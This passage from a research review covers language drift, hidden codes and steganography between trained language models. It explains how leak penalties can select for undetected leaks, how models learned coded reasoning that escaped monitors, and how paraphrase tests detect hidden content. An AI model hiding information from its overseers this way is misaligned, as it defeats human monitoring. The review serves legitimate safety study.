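- *Structural drift* makes messages less fluent or grammatical. After training on the reward alone, one producer wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. To detect this, the researchers measure how probable the message is according to a language model.
- *Semantic drift* changes what words refer to. Another producer wrote "the tent is in the tree", apparently meaning the ground. The researchers measure how probable the message is according to a model that also sees the target.
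- *Pragmatic drift* is a difference between the consumer's interpretation of a message and a person's. The message can be fluent and true. As a rough measure, the researchers compare the producer's success with its training partner and its success with people.

In the first experiments, the consumer trained along with the producer. The table shows how often the consumer and human readers chose the right image when the two images were similar.

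| How the producer learned | Its own consumer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, starting without English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together (multi-task learning) | 94% | 71% |
| Choosing among captions (product of experts) | 92% | 81% |
| Choosing among captions (noisy channel) | 83% | 86% |

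The producer that started without English did best with its own consumer, but people could only guess what its messages meant. Three producers that started with English became less useful to people than the one trained only on captions, although all three did better with their own consumers. The training reward alone would have shown steady improvement.

A further experiment isolated pragmatic drift by having the producer choose from up to five captions that people had written for the target, instead of writing its own. When training changed only how the producer chose, the consumer succeeded 88 percent of the time and people succeeded 92 percent of the time. When training also changed the networks both models used to process images, the consumer's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent.

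In one case, the producer chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. People had to guess, but the consumer chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two models had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. As with the answers hidden in a selection of words, only the choice of caption could convey the extra meaning, since every available caption was accurate.

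### What a fixed consumer prevents

Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained four of the producers with a fixed consumer. This consumer had learned from human-written captions chosen because they shared few words with the distractor's captions. The first two rows of the table show how well the consumer and human readers did with captions written by people.

| Source of the message | Fixed consumer | People |
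|---|---|---|
| Human captions, chosen at random | 72% | 81% |
| Human captions, chosen to exclude the distractor | 82% | 87% |
| Reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 81% | 75% |
| Multi-task learning | 80% | 68% |
| Product of experts | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy channel | 88% | 87% |

Compared with the first experiments, people's success rose by 6 points with the fine-tuned producer, 5 with the product of experts and 1 with the noisy channel, and fell by 3 with multi-task learning. The first experiments used 400 human choices per producer, so even a rise of 5 or 6 points is borderline evidence of an improvement.

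People did better than the fixed consumer with human captions, but the fixed consumer did better than people, by between 1 and 12 points, with the trained producers' messages. The producers had probably learned wording that suited this particular consumer, since it wasn't better at the game in general.

With a fixed consumer, the two models can't jointly change what "Mike has a hat" means. In terms of Rita and colleagues' formula, only the producer can reduce the co-adaptation loss, by adapting to how the consumer already reads. If the consumer reads a phrase differently from people, the producer can still learn to use it that way.

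A fixed consumer also has little effect on grammar if it understands ungrammatical text. Stöpler and colleagues hoped that the need to be understood would teach their producer better grammar, as it might for a child. Both models were small versions of T5, an older language model, and the consumer was further trained to answer questions. When the researchers removed all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", from the original passages in a preliminary test, the consumer's answers became only slightly worse.

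Without a penalty, the reward rose during training, but the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70 percent of it. With a strong length penalty, the producer wrote in a telegraphic style, dropping function words, and got worse at recognising grammatical sentences. A penalty based on how improbable the text was under the consumer model had much less effect on style, because it discourages odd phrasing as well as length. Grammar didn't improve in any of the runs.

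This is weak evidence about what such training could do for a better model, because the producer scored near chance on a grammar test before training began, and training lasted only 240 steps. When Stöpler and colleagues started with a producer that had seen much less text, the reward never rose and the output soon became nonsense.

The summaries could also be wrong and still score well. According to one passage, all the American flags left on the Moon were still standing except the one from Apollo 11. A summary that began with the claim that the Apollo 11 flags were standing earned 0.62 out of 1.

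### Codes between large language models

A model with frozen weights can still learn a code if its prompt can change. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) showed this in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization in a Referential Game*, using two models from different companies, GLM-5 as the producer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the consumer. The producer saw a string of four letters from an eight-letter alphabet and had to describe it with twelve symbols of two kinds. The consumer chose among eight strings.

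After some rounds, GEPA, which revises a prompt based on past attempts, rewrote each model's instructions using only that model's records. Both sets of instructions ended up with the same code, which numbered the eight letters and wrote each number as three binary digits. On new strings, the consumer succeeded 90.6 percent of the time. It could have reached 58.9 percent without knowing the code, by matching repeated letters to repeated blocks of symbols. Agreement may have been easier because a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote both sets of new instructions.

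A harder game had too few symbols to encode each letter separately, so the producer had to treat the whole string as one number. The consumer then succeeded only 11.2 percent of the time. When Anand and colleagues gave the consumer the producer's rule, it succeeded 96.8 percent of the time, so the difficulty was in discovering the code rather than using it. Changes to the training, including a penalty for using one message for two strings, led to a shared code in only some runs.

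These rules excluded English from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would abandon it on their own. The code was also easy to find because it was written in plain text in the prompts. A code stored in a model's weights would be harder to detect.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for a private language in a pair of models that trained together and could use ordinary English. The producer describes an *activation*, a list of numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text, and the consumer tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the pair had developed a private language, a paraphrase by another model should destroy it. Paraphrasing damaged the reconstruction only 2.1 percent as much as substituting a description of a different conversation. Denamganaï found no sign of a private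 language, but the study tested only one pair, and the paraphrasing model belonged to the same family as the producer.

The descriptions had a different weakness. With the consumer as the judge, the right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat versions with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from chance. Training only required that the consumer could rebuild the activation from the description, and one wrong detail makes little difference to that. So a message can be in ordinary English and still be a poor guide to which claims are true.

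Pressure for short messages can also lead to private shorthand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a producer and a consumer repeatedly discuss the same set of images, and both can see the earlier rounds. Rewarding success and brevity together leads them to form conventions, as people do in the same situation. These conventions shorten the messages, but someone who missed the earlier rounds may not understand them.

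### Comparing the remedies

One of the methods Lazaridou and colleagues tested is a KL penalty that keeps the producer's wording close to the original caption model's. It worked well against structural drift. The average log-probability of a message was −8.6 for the caption model, −442 after reward training without the penalty and −11.8 with it. But a KL penalty can't prevent the kind of pragmatic drift in "Mike has a hat", because that is a likely caption.

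Multi-task learning mixes the reward with continued training on human captions. Giving the captions ten times more weight made the messages more fluent but no more useful to people, whose success rate went from 71 to 69 percent. The order of training may matter too. Brandizzi's review describes experiments in which supervised training worked best at the beginning, while starting with self-play led to drift.

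Reranking leaves the caption model unchanged. The model writes 20 candidate captions, and reinforcement learning only affects which one the producer sends. The noisy-channel version multiplies two probabilities:

score(s) = P(target | s, both images) × P(s | target image)

The producer scores each caption by multiplying its own estimate of how likely a reader is to choose the target after reading the caption by how likely the caption model is to write it. Suppose "Mike has a hat" has a caption probability of 0.3 but fits both images, so a reader would choose the target half the time. Its score is 0.15. A more specific caption with a probability of 0.2 that leads readers to the target 90 percent of the time scores 0.18, so the producer is more likely to send it.

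The product-of-experts version learns a score for each caption without estimating what a reader would choose. In the runs with the fixed consumer, it ignored the caption probability when choosing. It did best with that consumer but had a gap of 7 points with people, compared with 1 point for the noisy channel.

With either kind of consumer, only the two reranking methods made the producer more useful to people than the caption model it started from. Some of this advantage may be unrelated to drift, because the rerankers saw both images and the fine-tuned producer saw only the target. Reranking can't produce a message that the original model would never write. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model whose samples don't fit the situation.

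Another approach is to include people, or a model of how people read, in the training. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 45 people and several language models learned an artificial language with words such as "watopo" and then used it in a referential game. According to the summary in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), every kind of pair developed a useful vocabulary, but those that people and models developed together were closer to human conventions. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) uses a listener model that estimates where a person would look while reading a description. Rewarding the speaker for guiding this estimated gaze led to much better descriptions than rewarding only the final choice. The estimated gaze also shows which words help the reader.

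## Could a readable message carry hidden information?

A message in fluent English can still carry information that the consumer can use but other readers cannot see. This is called *steganography*. The "Read the question slowly" code would count, because a person would take the sentence for ordinary advice. Visible drift, such as "it is camping camping", is not steganography, and neither is an openly stated answer, such as "The answer is 50".

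Training could lead a model to hide information in its messages without anyone planning it, if the text passes as ordinary, the consumer can decode it, and the result earns reward. Whether the text passes as ordinary depends on who checks it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that a more powerful monitor may detect what a weaker one misses. They also require that the model use the hidden content, so an odd word choice is harmless if changing it would not change the consumer's answer.

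### Photographs hidden in maps

An early case of unintended hiding involved images. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied two networks trained together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One turned a photograph into a map, and the other turned the map back into a photograph. Training favoured maps that looked real and final photographs that matched the originals.

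The second network reproduced details of the photograph that it should have had to guess, because a map shows much less than a photograph. In one example, it restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof was plain grey in the map. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

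The map had to look real, and the second network had to be able to reconstruct the photograph from it. Hiding the photograph's details in the map met both requirements. Training the networks together also made the hiding easier. Chu and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a map to make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed shrank during training, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to faint signals, a form of co-adaptation.

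Hiding information is harder in text than in images. A network can shift a pixel slightly and learn exactly how the shift affects the final error, but a model writing messages has to choose whole words and learns only from a score.

### What a fixed consumer can decode

With a fixed consumer, the producer can use only associations the consumer already has. Suppose that each of two options is right half the time, and that the consumer would otherwise guess. Let q₁ be how often it chooses the first option after reading "slowly", and q₂ how often it does so after "carefully". A producer that knows the answer and picks its word accordingly achieves an accuracy of

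½ + ½(q₁ − q₂)

A consumer that had learned the code would have q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0, and would always be right. A fixed consumer might have q₁ = 0.52 and q₂ = 0.48 by accident of its earlier training, and would then be right only 52 percent of the time. Such a weak association is also hard to find, because the producer would have to try each word about 1,250 times before the 4-point difference reached twice its standard error. However, the producer can try thousands of phrases during a long training run, and the reward reinforces whichever ones affect the consumer most.

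Some existing associations are much stronger. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story. When a reader saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret, it was right up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In one story written with the secret "lighthouse", an old man climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

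The models had no training in this game, so the readers must have relied on associations they already had. Different models shared these associations. When DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the stories, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right one 87 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 itself. A person might well guess "lighthouse" too, so this is closer to an accidental hint than to a secret code.

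The leak also depended on how much freedom the writer had. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because several models wrote the same joke whatever the secret was. A one-sentence hint about a discount leaves the writer fewer choices than a story does, though a long explanation leaves more.

Holtzman and West also told the models to avoid every theme connected with the secret. Opus then picked the right story only 25 percent of the time, because its stories were so far from the secret that the other story seemed a better match. The text still contained information, since a reader that reversed its choice would have been right 75 percent of the time. But a fixed consumer that didn't reverse its choice would usually be wrong, so a downstream reward would discourage such messages.

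### What loosens the limit

A consumer with fixed weights can still learn within its context, the text it can see while it answers. In an experiment in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a model that remembered earlier exchanges, and whether its guesses had been right, learned to infer private information from ordinary-looking messages. Without that memory, the same model could infer almost nothing from them. Most of the consumers described so far read one message and start afresh with the next question, but an agent that receives advice throughout a long task may be able to see its earlier exchanges and signs of whether the advice worked.

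Training a consumer on the messages creates another way for them to carry hidden information, especially if the two models have a common origin. *Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait through training data that seems unrelated to it. In the example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher model is prompted to love owls and then continues sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains on these sequences and afterwards names owls when asked about animals.

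Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found that it persisted after they filtered out explicit references to the animal. They attributed it to the models' shared starting weights. Under certain conditions, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher moves toward the teacher's weights when it learns to imitate any of the teacher's outputs. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary.

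Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose histories differed in known ways. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in those cases.

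| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

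Even the smallest shares are more than three times what chance would usually produce. A common origin therefore makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Part of the signal was just how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, they still got 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

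Subliminal learning can happen without any incentive to hide information, since nobody rewarded the teacher for passing on its preference. It requires the student to train on the teacher's output, and a fixed consumer never does. But Cetin and colleagues' students train on the producer's explanations, and a developer might later fine-tune any consumer on messages that worked well. Deleting sentences that mention an unwanted trait may not remove the trait from such data. However, the teacher in the subliminal learning experiments passes on a general preference rather than the answer to a particular question.

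### How a leak penalty can favour hidden leaks

When the producer has the answer, training does not favor hiding it in the message unless giving it away is penalized. With that penalty, a leak that goes undetected earns more reward than an open one.

Suppose a message leads to a right answer with probability a, and the detector flags it with probability d. If the penalty cancels the reward for every flagged message, the average reward is a(1 − d). The numbers below are invented.

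| Message | Consumer's accuracy, a | Chance of a flag, d | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Leaks the answer less obviously | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Gives evidence | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The penalty removes almost all the reward for stating the answer, but the less obvious leak still earns more reward than the evidence. A detector can therefore perform well on a test set of typical leaks and fail on the ones that training selects. However, the producer may settle on evidence if it often writes evidence and almost never writes a leak that the detector misses.

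Experiments support the concern. Skaf and colleagues found that penalising certain words in a model's visible reasoning could lead it to write coded text that escaped the penalty, while still solving the task in the same way. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learn to pass on a hidden message far more easily than they learn to reason in hidden form. A producer that already knows the answer only needs to learn to pass on a hidden message.

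Both studies induced or rewarded the behaviour, so they do not show how often it arises when the only reward is a fixed consumer's accuracy. No published study seems to have measured that.

The closest test may be *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024), in which Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning that let it answer a question without seeing the question again. They rewarded reasoning more when it made the right answer more probable, and used a KL penalty to discourage unusual text. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 19.6 to 57.1 percent.

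As training continued, the reasoning also became more useful to three other models, including GPT-2, a small, old model. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was in ordinary language, because GPT-2 should not be able to decode sophisticated steganography. This is good evidence against a private code, though GPT-2 would also benefit from text that contained the answer. The writer and reader also shared weights that changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show what a writer would learn with a fixed reader.

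### The paraphrase test

Paraphrasing, which Denamganaï used to look for a private language, can also test for information hidden in a message's exact wording. A third model rewrites the message, and the share of the benefit that survives is

(accuracy with the rewritten message − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the original message − accuracy alone)

Suppose the consumer scores 60 percent alone and 80 percent with the message. If it scores 78 percent with the rewritten message, 18 of the 20 points remain, or 90 percent of the gain. If it scores 64 percent, only 20 percent of the gain remains. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fall from 80 to 78 could be due to chance, but the fall to 64 could not.

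Rewriting can also cause a large loss by removing real content. "The 40 dollars is 80 percent of the original price" might become "The sale price is a fraction of the original price", which is true but no longer helps. The test therefore needs a control in which the same model also rewrites messages written by people. Suppose human-written hints raise accuracy from 60 to 76 percent, and to only 72 percent after rewriting, so they keep 75 percent of their benefit. Trained messages that keep 70 percent would then give little cause for suspicion, but trained messages that keep only 20 percent would be suspicious. Even then, the lost benefit may have come from a trigger phrase that happened to sway the consumer, not from a code.

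Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained the same kind of pair that Denamganaï examined, which turns activations into descriptions and back. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences made the reconstruction worse than the other rewrites did, as one would expect, because a summary discards content.

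Both models had first trained on summaries written by Claude. In early experiments without this step, some producers' text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that hidden codes would probably emerge under enough training pressure, but they did not observe any.

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) argue that the rewriting model must be too weak to read the hidden content and preserve it. A model related to the consumer may also be a poor choice. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), outside readers from the same family as the intended reader seemed able to decode part of the coded text, although stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the difference.

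Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even Roger and Greenblatt's best methods for hiding information in text to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte. That leaves little room for hidden reasoning, but the answer to a yes-or-no question is only one bit, which would fit in about 330 characters at that rate.

Paraphrasing also preserves information that depends on meaning instead of wording. A rewritten story about a spiral staircase and a great lens would still suggest a lighthouse. Likewise, if a producer signals the answer through its choice of facts, a faithful paraphrase will include the same facts.

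*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests activation descriptions, and shows that a message's apparent meaning may matter little to the model that reads it. One pair of models started from deliberately false descriptions of the text. After training, 99.3 percent of the pair's claims were still implausible, compared with about 92 percent for a normal pair. Yet the first pair's reconstruction explained 68 percent of the variation in the activations, close to the normal pair's 70 percent.

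The false claims may have varied with the text in a pattern that the consumer learned to read. A more innocent possibility is that a few correct details were enough, such as the last word of the text, which the descriptions usually quoted correctly. In support of this, a pair trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerned that last word, reached 67 percent. A paraphrase would preserve both the false claims and the correct details, so the test could not show which explanation was right.

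## Do the messages still help when a different model reads them?

A producer that trains with one fixed consumer can learn that consumer's quirks along with the subject. The consumer may follow numbered steps better than a paragraph, accept any answer labeled "official answer key", or lack a fact that most other models have learned. Messages that fit these quirks earn reward even if they would help no other model.

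Giving the same messages to a different consumer tests for this. In the shirt example, another model should also benefit from "The 40 dollars is 80 percent of the original price", but it would have no reason to connect "slowly" with the first option. The *transfer ratio* measures how much of the benefit remains:

transfer ratio = gain with the new consumer / gain with the training consumer

A model's gain is its score with the messages minus its score without them. If the messages raise the training consumer's score from 60 to 80 percent and a new consumer's from 70 to 80 percent, the ratio of the new consumer's gain to the training consumer's is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the two gain equally, and a negative ratio means the messages lower the new consumer's score.

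### The same advice with new consumers

Asawa and colleagues trained their producers with inexpensive consumers and then gave the advice to stronger models, some from other companies. The first row for each task shows the consumer used in training.

| Task and measure | Consumer | Alone | With advice | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 76.8 | 12.0 | – |
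| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 | – |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 | 0.39 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | 4.7 fewer | – |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 | 5.4 fewer | 1.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 fewer | 0.21 |

On the tax questions, the advice helped GPT-5.2 more than it helped GPT-4.1 mini, the model used in training. Without advice, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4.1 mini, so it had almost as many mistakes to fix, and it may have been better at acting on criticism. GPT-5.2 also got a second attempt at each question, which may account for part of its gain. With only 25 test questions, the ratio of GPT-5.2's gain to GPT-4.1 mini's is very uncertain. It would have been 2.3 if GPT-4.1 mini had gained two questions instead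 of three, and 1.15 if it had gained four.

In the software results, the ratio also depends on the unit. The advice saved the three consumers 25, 17 and 12 percent of their steps. Calculated from these percentages, the ratios are about 0.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.5 for GPT-5, instead of 1.1 and 0.21.

### When there is little left to gain

GPT-5 scored 46.2 on Kalamang without advice, already close to a human expert's 51.6, so its low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the advice suited only GPT-4o mini. Even matching the expert would have raised GPT-5's score by only 5.4 points, for a ratio of 0.43.

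We can allow for this by comparing how much of the gap to the expert each consumer closed. GPT-4o mini closed 69 percent of its gap, Claude Haiku 4.5 closed 43 percent and GPT-5 closed 30 percent. On this measure, the transfer ratios are 0.63 for Haiku and 0.43 for GPT-5, so limited headroom explains much of the shortfall but not all of it.

The three models started 13 points apart but ended within 3 points of one another. That would make sense if the advice gave each model much the same knowledge and the stronger models already had some of it. Asawa and colleagues likewise suggest that GPT-5 had filled most of the gap on its own.

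*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* gives a clearer test because its new consumers had plenty of room to improve. The producer trained with Qwen3-4B on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The study tested this producer and an untrained copy with three other models. In the first setting, the consumer searched 20 supplied passages.

| Consumer | No advice | Untrained producer | Trained producer | Ratio of gains over no advice | Ratio of gains over the untrained producer |
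|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training consumer) | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Between a third and a half of the total gain carried over to other models. The models rank differently in the last column. Qwen3-30B has the highest ratio when the baseline is no advice, but the untrained producer's advice accounts for about half of its gain. Kimi K3 did worse with the untrained producer's advice than alone, so training made more difference for that model.

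When the consumers had to search Wikipedia instead, Qwen3-4B gained 10.8 points, Kimi K3 gained 6.2, and the other two gained only 0.8 each. Each score has a standard error of more than 2 points, so a gain of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. Those two models still got over 70 percent of the questions wrong, so they had room to improve, though many of those questions may have been impossible to answer with their searches.

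### Advice that fits one model's habits

Asawa and colleagues trained models to write advice for GPT-4o mini on three personalisation tasks, then gave the advice to GPT-5. It helped GPT-5 on all three, but worked less well than with GPT-4o mini on review length and on writing maths solutions in each student's preferred style. They attribute this to advice tailored too closely to GPT-4o mini. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the advice raised the review-length score from 0.43 to 0.84, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o mini.

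The score for review length shows how this can happen. If a user wants P words and the consumer writes L, the score is

1 / (1 + |L − P| / P)

A message can score lower with a new consumer even when that consumer understands and follows it, because the message may correct for an error that only the training consumer makes. Suppose a user wants 500 words and the training consumer always writes 25 percent more than it is told to. The producer can learn to ask for 400, so the training consumer writes 500 and scores 1. A new consumer that follows instructions exactly will write 400 and score only 0.83.

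*Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) found a larger shortfall. Its producer wrote structured lessons for a fixed consumer, Qwen3-4B. The lessons also helped other models, but the score was 27.9 percent with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 44.8 percent with Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests training with several consumers together.

### Training with several consumers

Zhou and colleagues train their producer to rewrite questions for a pool of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Questions move between these models during training, so a trick that works on only one of them is less useful to the producer.

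Suppose clear rewriting adds 10 points with each of the three consumers, while a trigger phrase adds 20 points with one and nothing with the others. A producer trained only with the susceptible consumer gains more from the trigger phrase. If the three consumers share the questions equally, the trigger phrase adds only 6.7 points on average, so the producer gains more from clear rewriting. But if the susceptible consumer gets more than half the questions, the trigger phrase again adds more. This could matter in practice, because more questions moved to the weaker consumers as the producer improved.

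The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics and science.

| Consumer | In the training pool? | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | yes | 31.8% | 39.0% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | yes | 48.5% | 52.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | no | 63.0% | 64.8% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | no | 60.4% | 63.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | no | 33.3% | 38.7% | 5.5 |
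| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | no | 38.4% | 42.8% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | no | 54.1% | 57.4% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion | no | 18.6% | 22.5% | 3.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | no | 25.9% | 31.4% | 5.5 |

The seven unseen models gained an average of 3.9 points, about 0.7 times the average of 5.8 gained by the two from the pool. The model that already scored highest gained the least. DeepSeek-MoE had the most room to improve but gained less than several better models, perhaps because it often couldn't solve even a clear question. Zhou and colleagues examined the failures on one maths test and found that in 85 percent of them, the rewritten question was sound but the consumer still got it wrong.

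They also trained three producers with a single consumer each and tested them with three larger models not used in training. The larger models averaged 67.1 percent when given the original questions, 69.7 to 70.0 percent with messages from the single-consumer producers, and 70.8 percent with messages from the producer trained on the pool. Training with one consumer gave 70 to 80 percent of the gain from training with the pool. Even the producer trained only with the 0.6-billion-parameter model raised the score of a model 120 times larger by about 4 points.

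The adaptive pool appeared to matter more in another experiment, where removing it reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 from 54.0 to 48.2 percent, not far above the model's 46.1 percent with no rewriting. The single-consumer comparison did not include that model, so it is hard to tell why the two results differ so much.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the smallest Qwen3 model in the pool with Llama 3.2, which made almost no difference to either model's scores. Llama's average on three tests stayed at 51.7 percent even though the producer had now trained with it, and the Qwen3 model's average went from 49.8 to 50.3 percent. If the producer had mostly learned its consumers' habits, Llama should have improved and the Qwen3 model should have got worse.

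The rewritten questions suggest why the messages still help other models. One original question was to find the sum of all the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The producer rewrote it as the sum of an arithmetic series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3, which would help most readers, including people. However, Zhou and colleagues expect the producer to keep some biases from its training pool. They also tested only questions whose answers a program could check.

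### The case for training with one consumer

There can also be a good reason for a message to suit one consumer better than another, since advice that one model needs may be redundant for another. Agrawal and colleagues train each producer for a particular consumer for this reason.

Agrawal and colleagues tested their producers with older versions of the same consumers. They also swapped the producers trained with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so each advised the other model. Their method, AdviSD, had learned the most from its original consumer's mistakes, and it also did better than every alternative they tested in all four cases. In both swaps, it beat a producer trained on the downstream reward alone by 3.1 points. However, the swapped producers did worse than producers trained with the consumer they were advising, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that transfer does not replace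 training for a specific consumer.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* studies this question in creative writing, where there are no correct answers and another model has to judge quality. In a first experiment, a judge model rated criticism from larger producers more highly, but the same consumer followed it no better on average, and its revisions improved only slightly more. Larger consumers given the same criticism followed it more closely, and their revisions improved more.

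The study then trained three producers from the same starting model, each with a different consumer. It used the producers' criticism to create training data for one target model, Qwen3-8B, and measured how much that model's own writing improved.

| Consumer the producer trained with | Qwen3-8B's score | Gain | Share of the matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.33 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 74.62 | 2.29 | 63% |
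| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 75.08 | 2.75 | 76% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (matched) | 75.96 | 3.63 | 100% |

This design avoids the headroom problem because the same consumer receives criticism from three producers, whereas the usual transfer ratio compares two consumers that may have different amounts left to gain. The matched producer did best, though most of the benefit did not depend on the match. These gains came after Qwen3-8B was trained on the revisions, so they may not apply to a fixed consumer that only reads the messages.

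The same study tested whether the criticism helped because it addressed the specific draft being revised. Before the consumer was trained, matched criticism improved revisions by 2.78 points. Criticism of a different draft improved them by 0.55, less than the 0.97 from revising with no criticism. If a general trigger phrase had caused the improvement, swapping the criticism should not have removed it. The swap wouldn't detect a trigger phrase tied to a particular answer, such as "Official answer key: 50", because that phrase would also stop helping when moved to a question with a different answer.

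A transfer ratio can be low because the new consumer has little room to improve, because it needs different help, or because the messages depend on a quirk of the first consumer. If a producer trained with the new consumer achieves a large gain, the new consumer did have room to improve.

### Prompts that look like nonsense

Messages with a high transfer ratio may still be unintelligible to people. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find short prompts for classifying text and changing its style. It found that the best prompts were often incoherent but still worked well when moved to other language models. It proposed finding prompts with small models to save compute, then using them with larger ones, but left open why the prompts transferred.

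In one task from *Unnatural language processing* (2023), a model has to name the continent a place belongs to. Putting "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place's name worked better than putting "belongs to the continent of" there. The study found that models processed such prompts differently from human-written ones at every stage, and suggested that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language. It did not explain why the nonsense worked better.

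Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took ordinary prompts and searched for replacements that would make a model behave the same way. Many of the replacements, which they call evil twins, were unintelligible to people. These also worked on models other than the one used for the search.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied such prompts in six models of different sizes and families, and found more order in them than earlier work had. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, and human experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens afterwards. Some of the changes made to these prompts had similar effects on natural text. The researchers therefore think the prompts work because of how language models process language in general, which would also help explain why the prompts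 transfer. This explanation fits poorly with the idea of a separate pathway, but neither study settles the question.

These searches could use any string of tokens, whereas most producers in recent studies start out writing fluent English. Their prompts can also transfer to other models. Singhal and colleagues report that their producer's prompts improved the performance of a consumer six times as large as the one used in training, and of some models from other families. Starting from English makes nonsense less likely, but a fluent message can still work for reasons a person would not notice.

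### Weaknesses that models share

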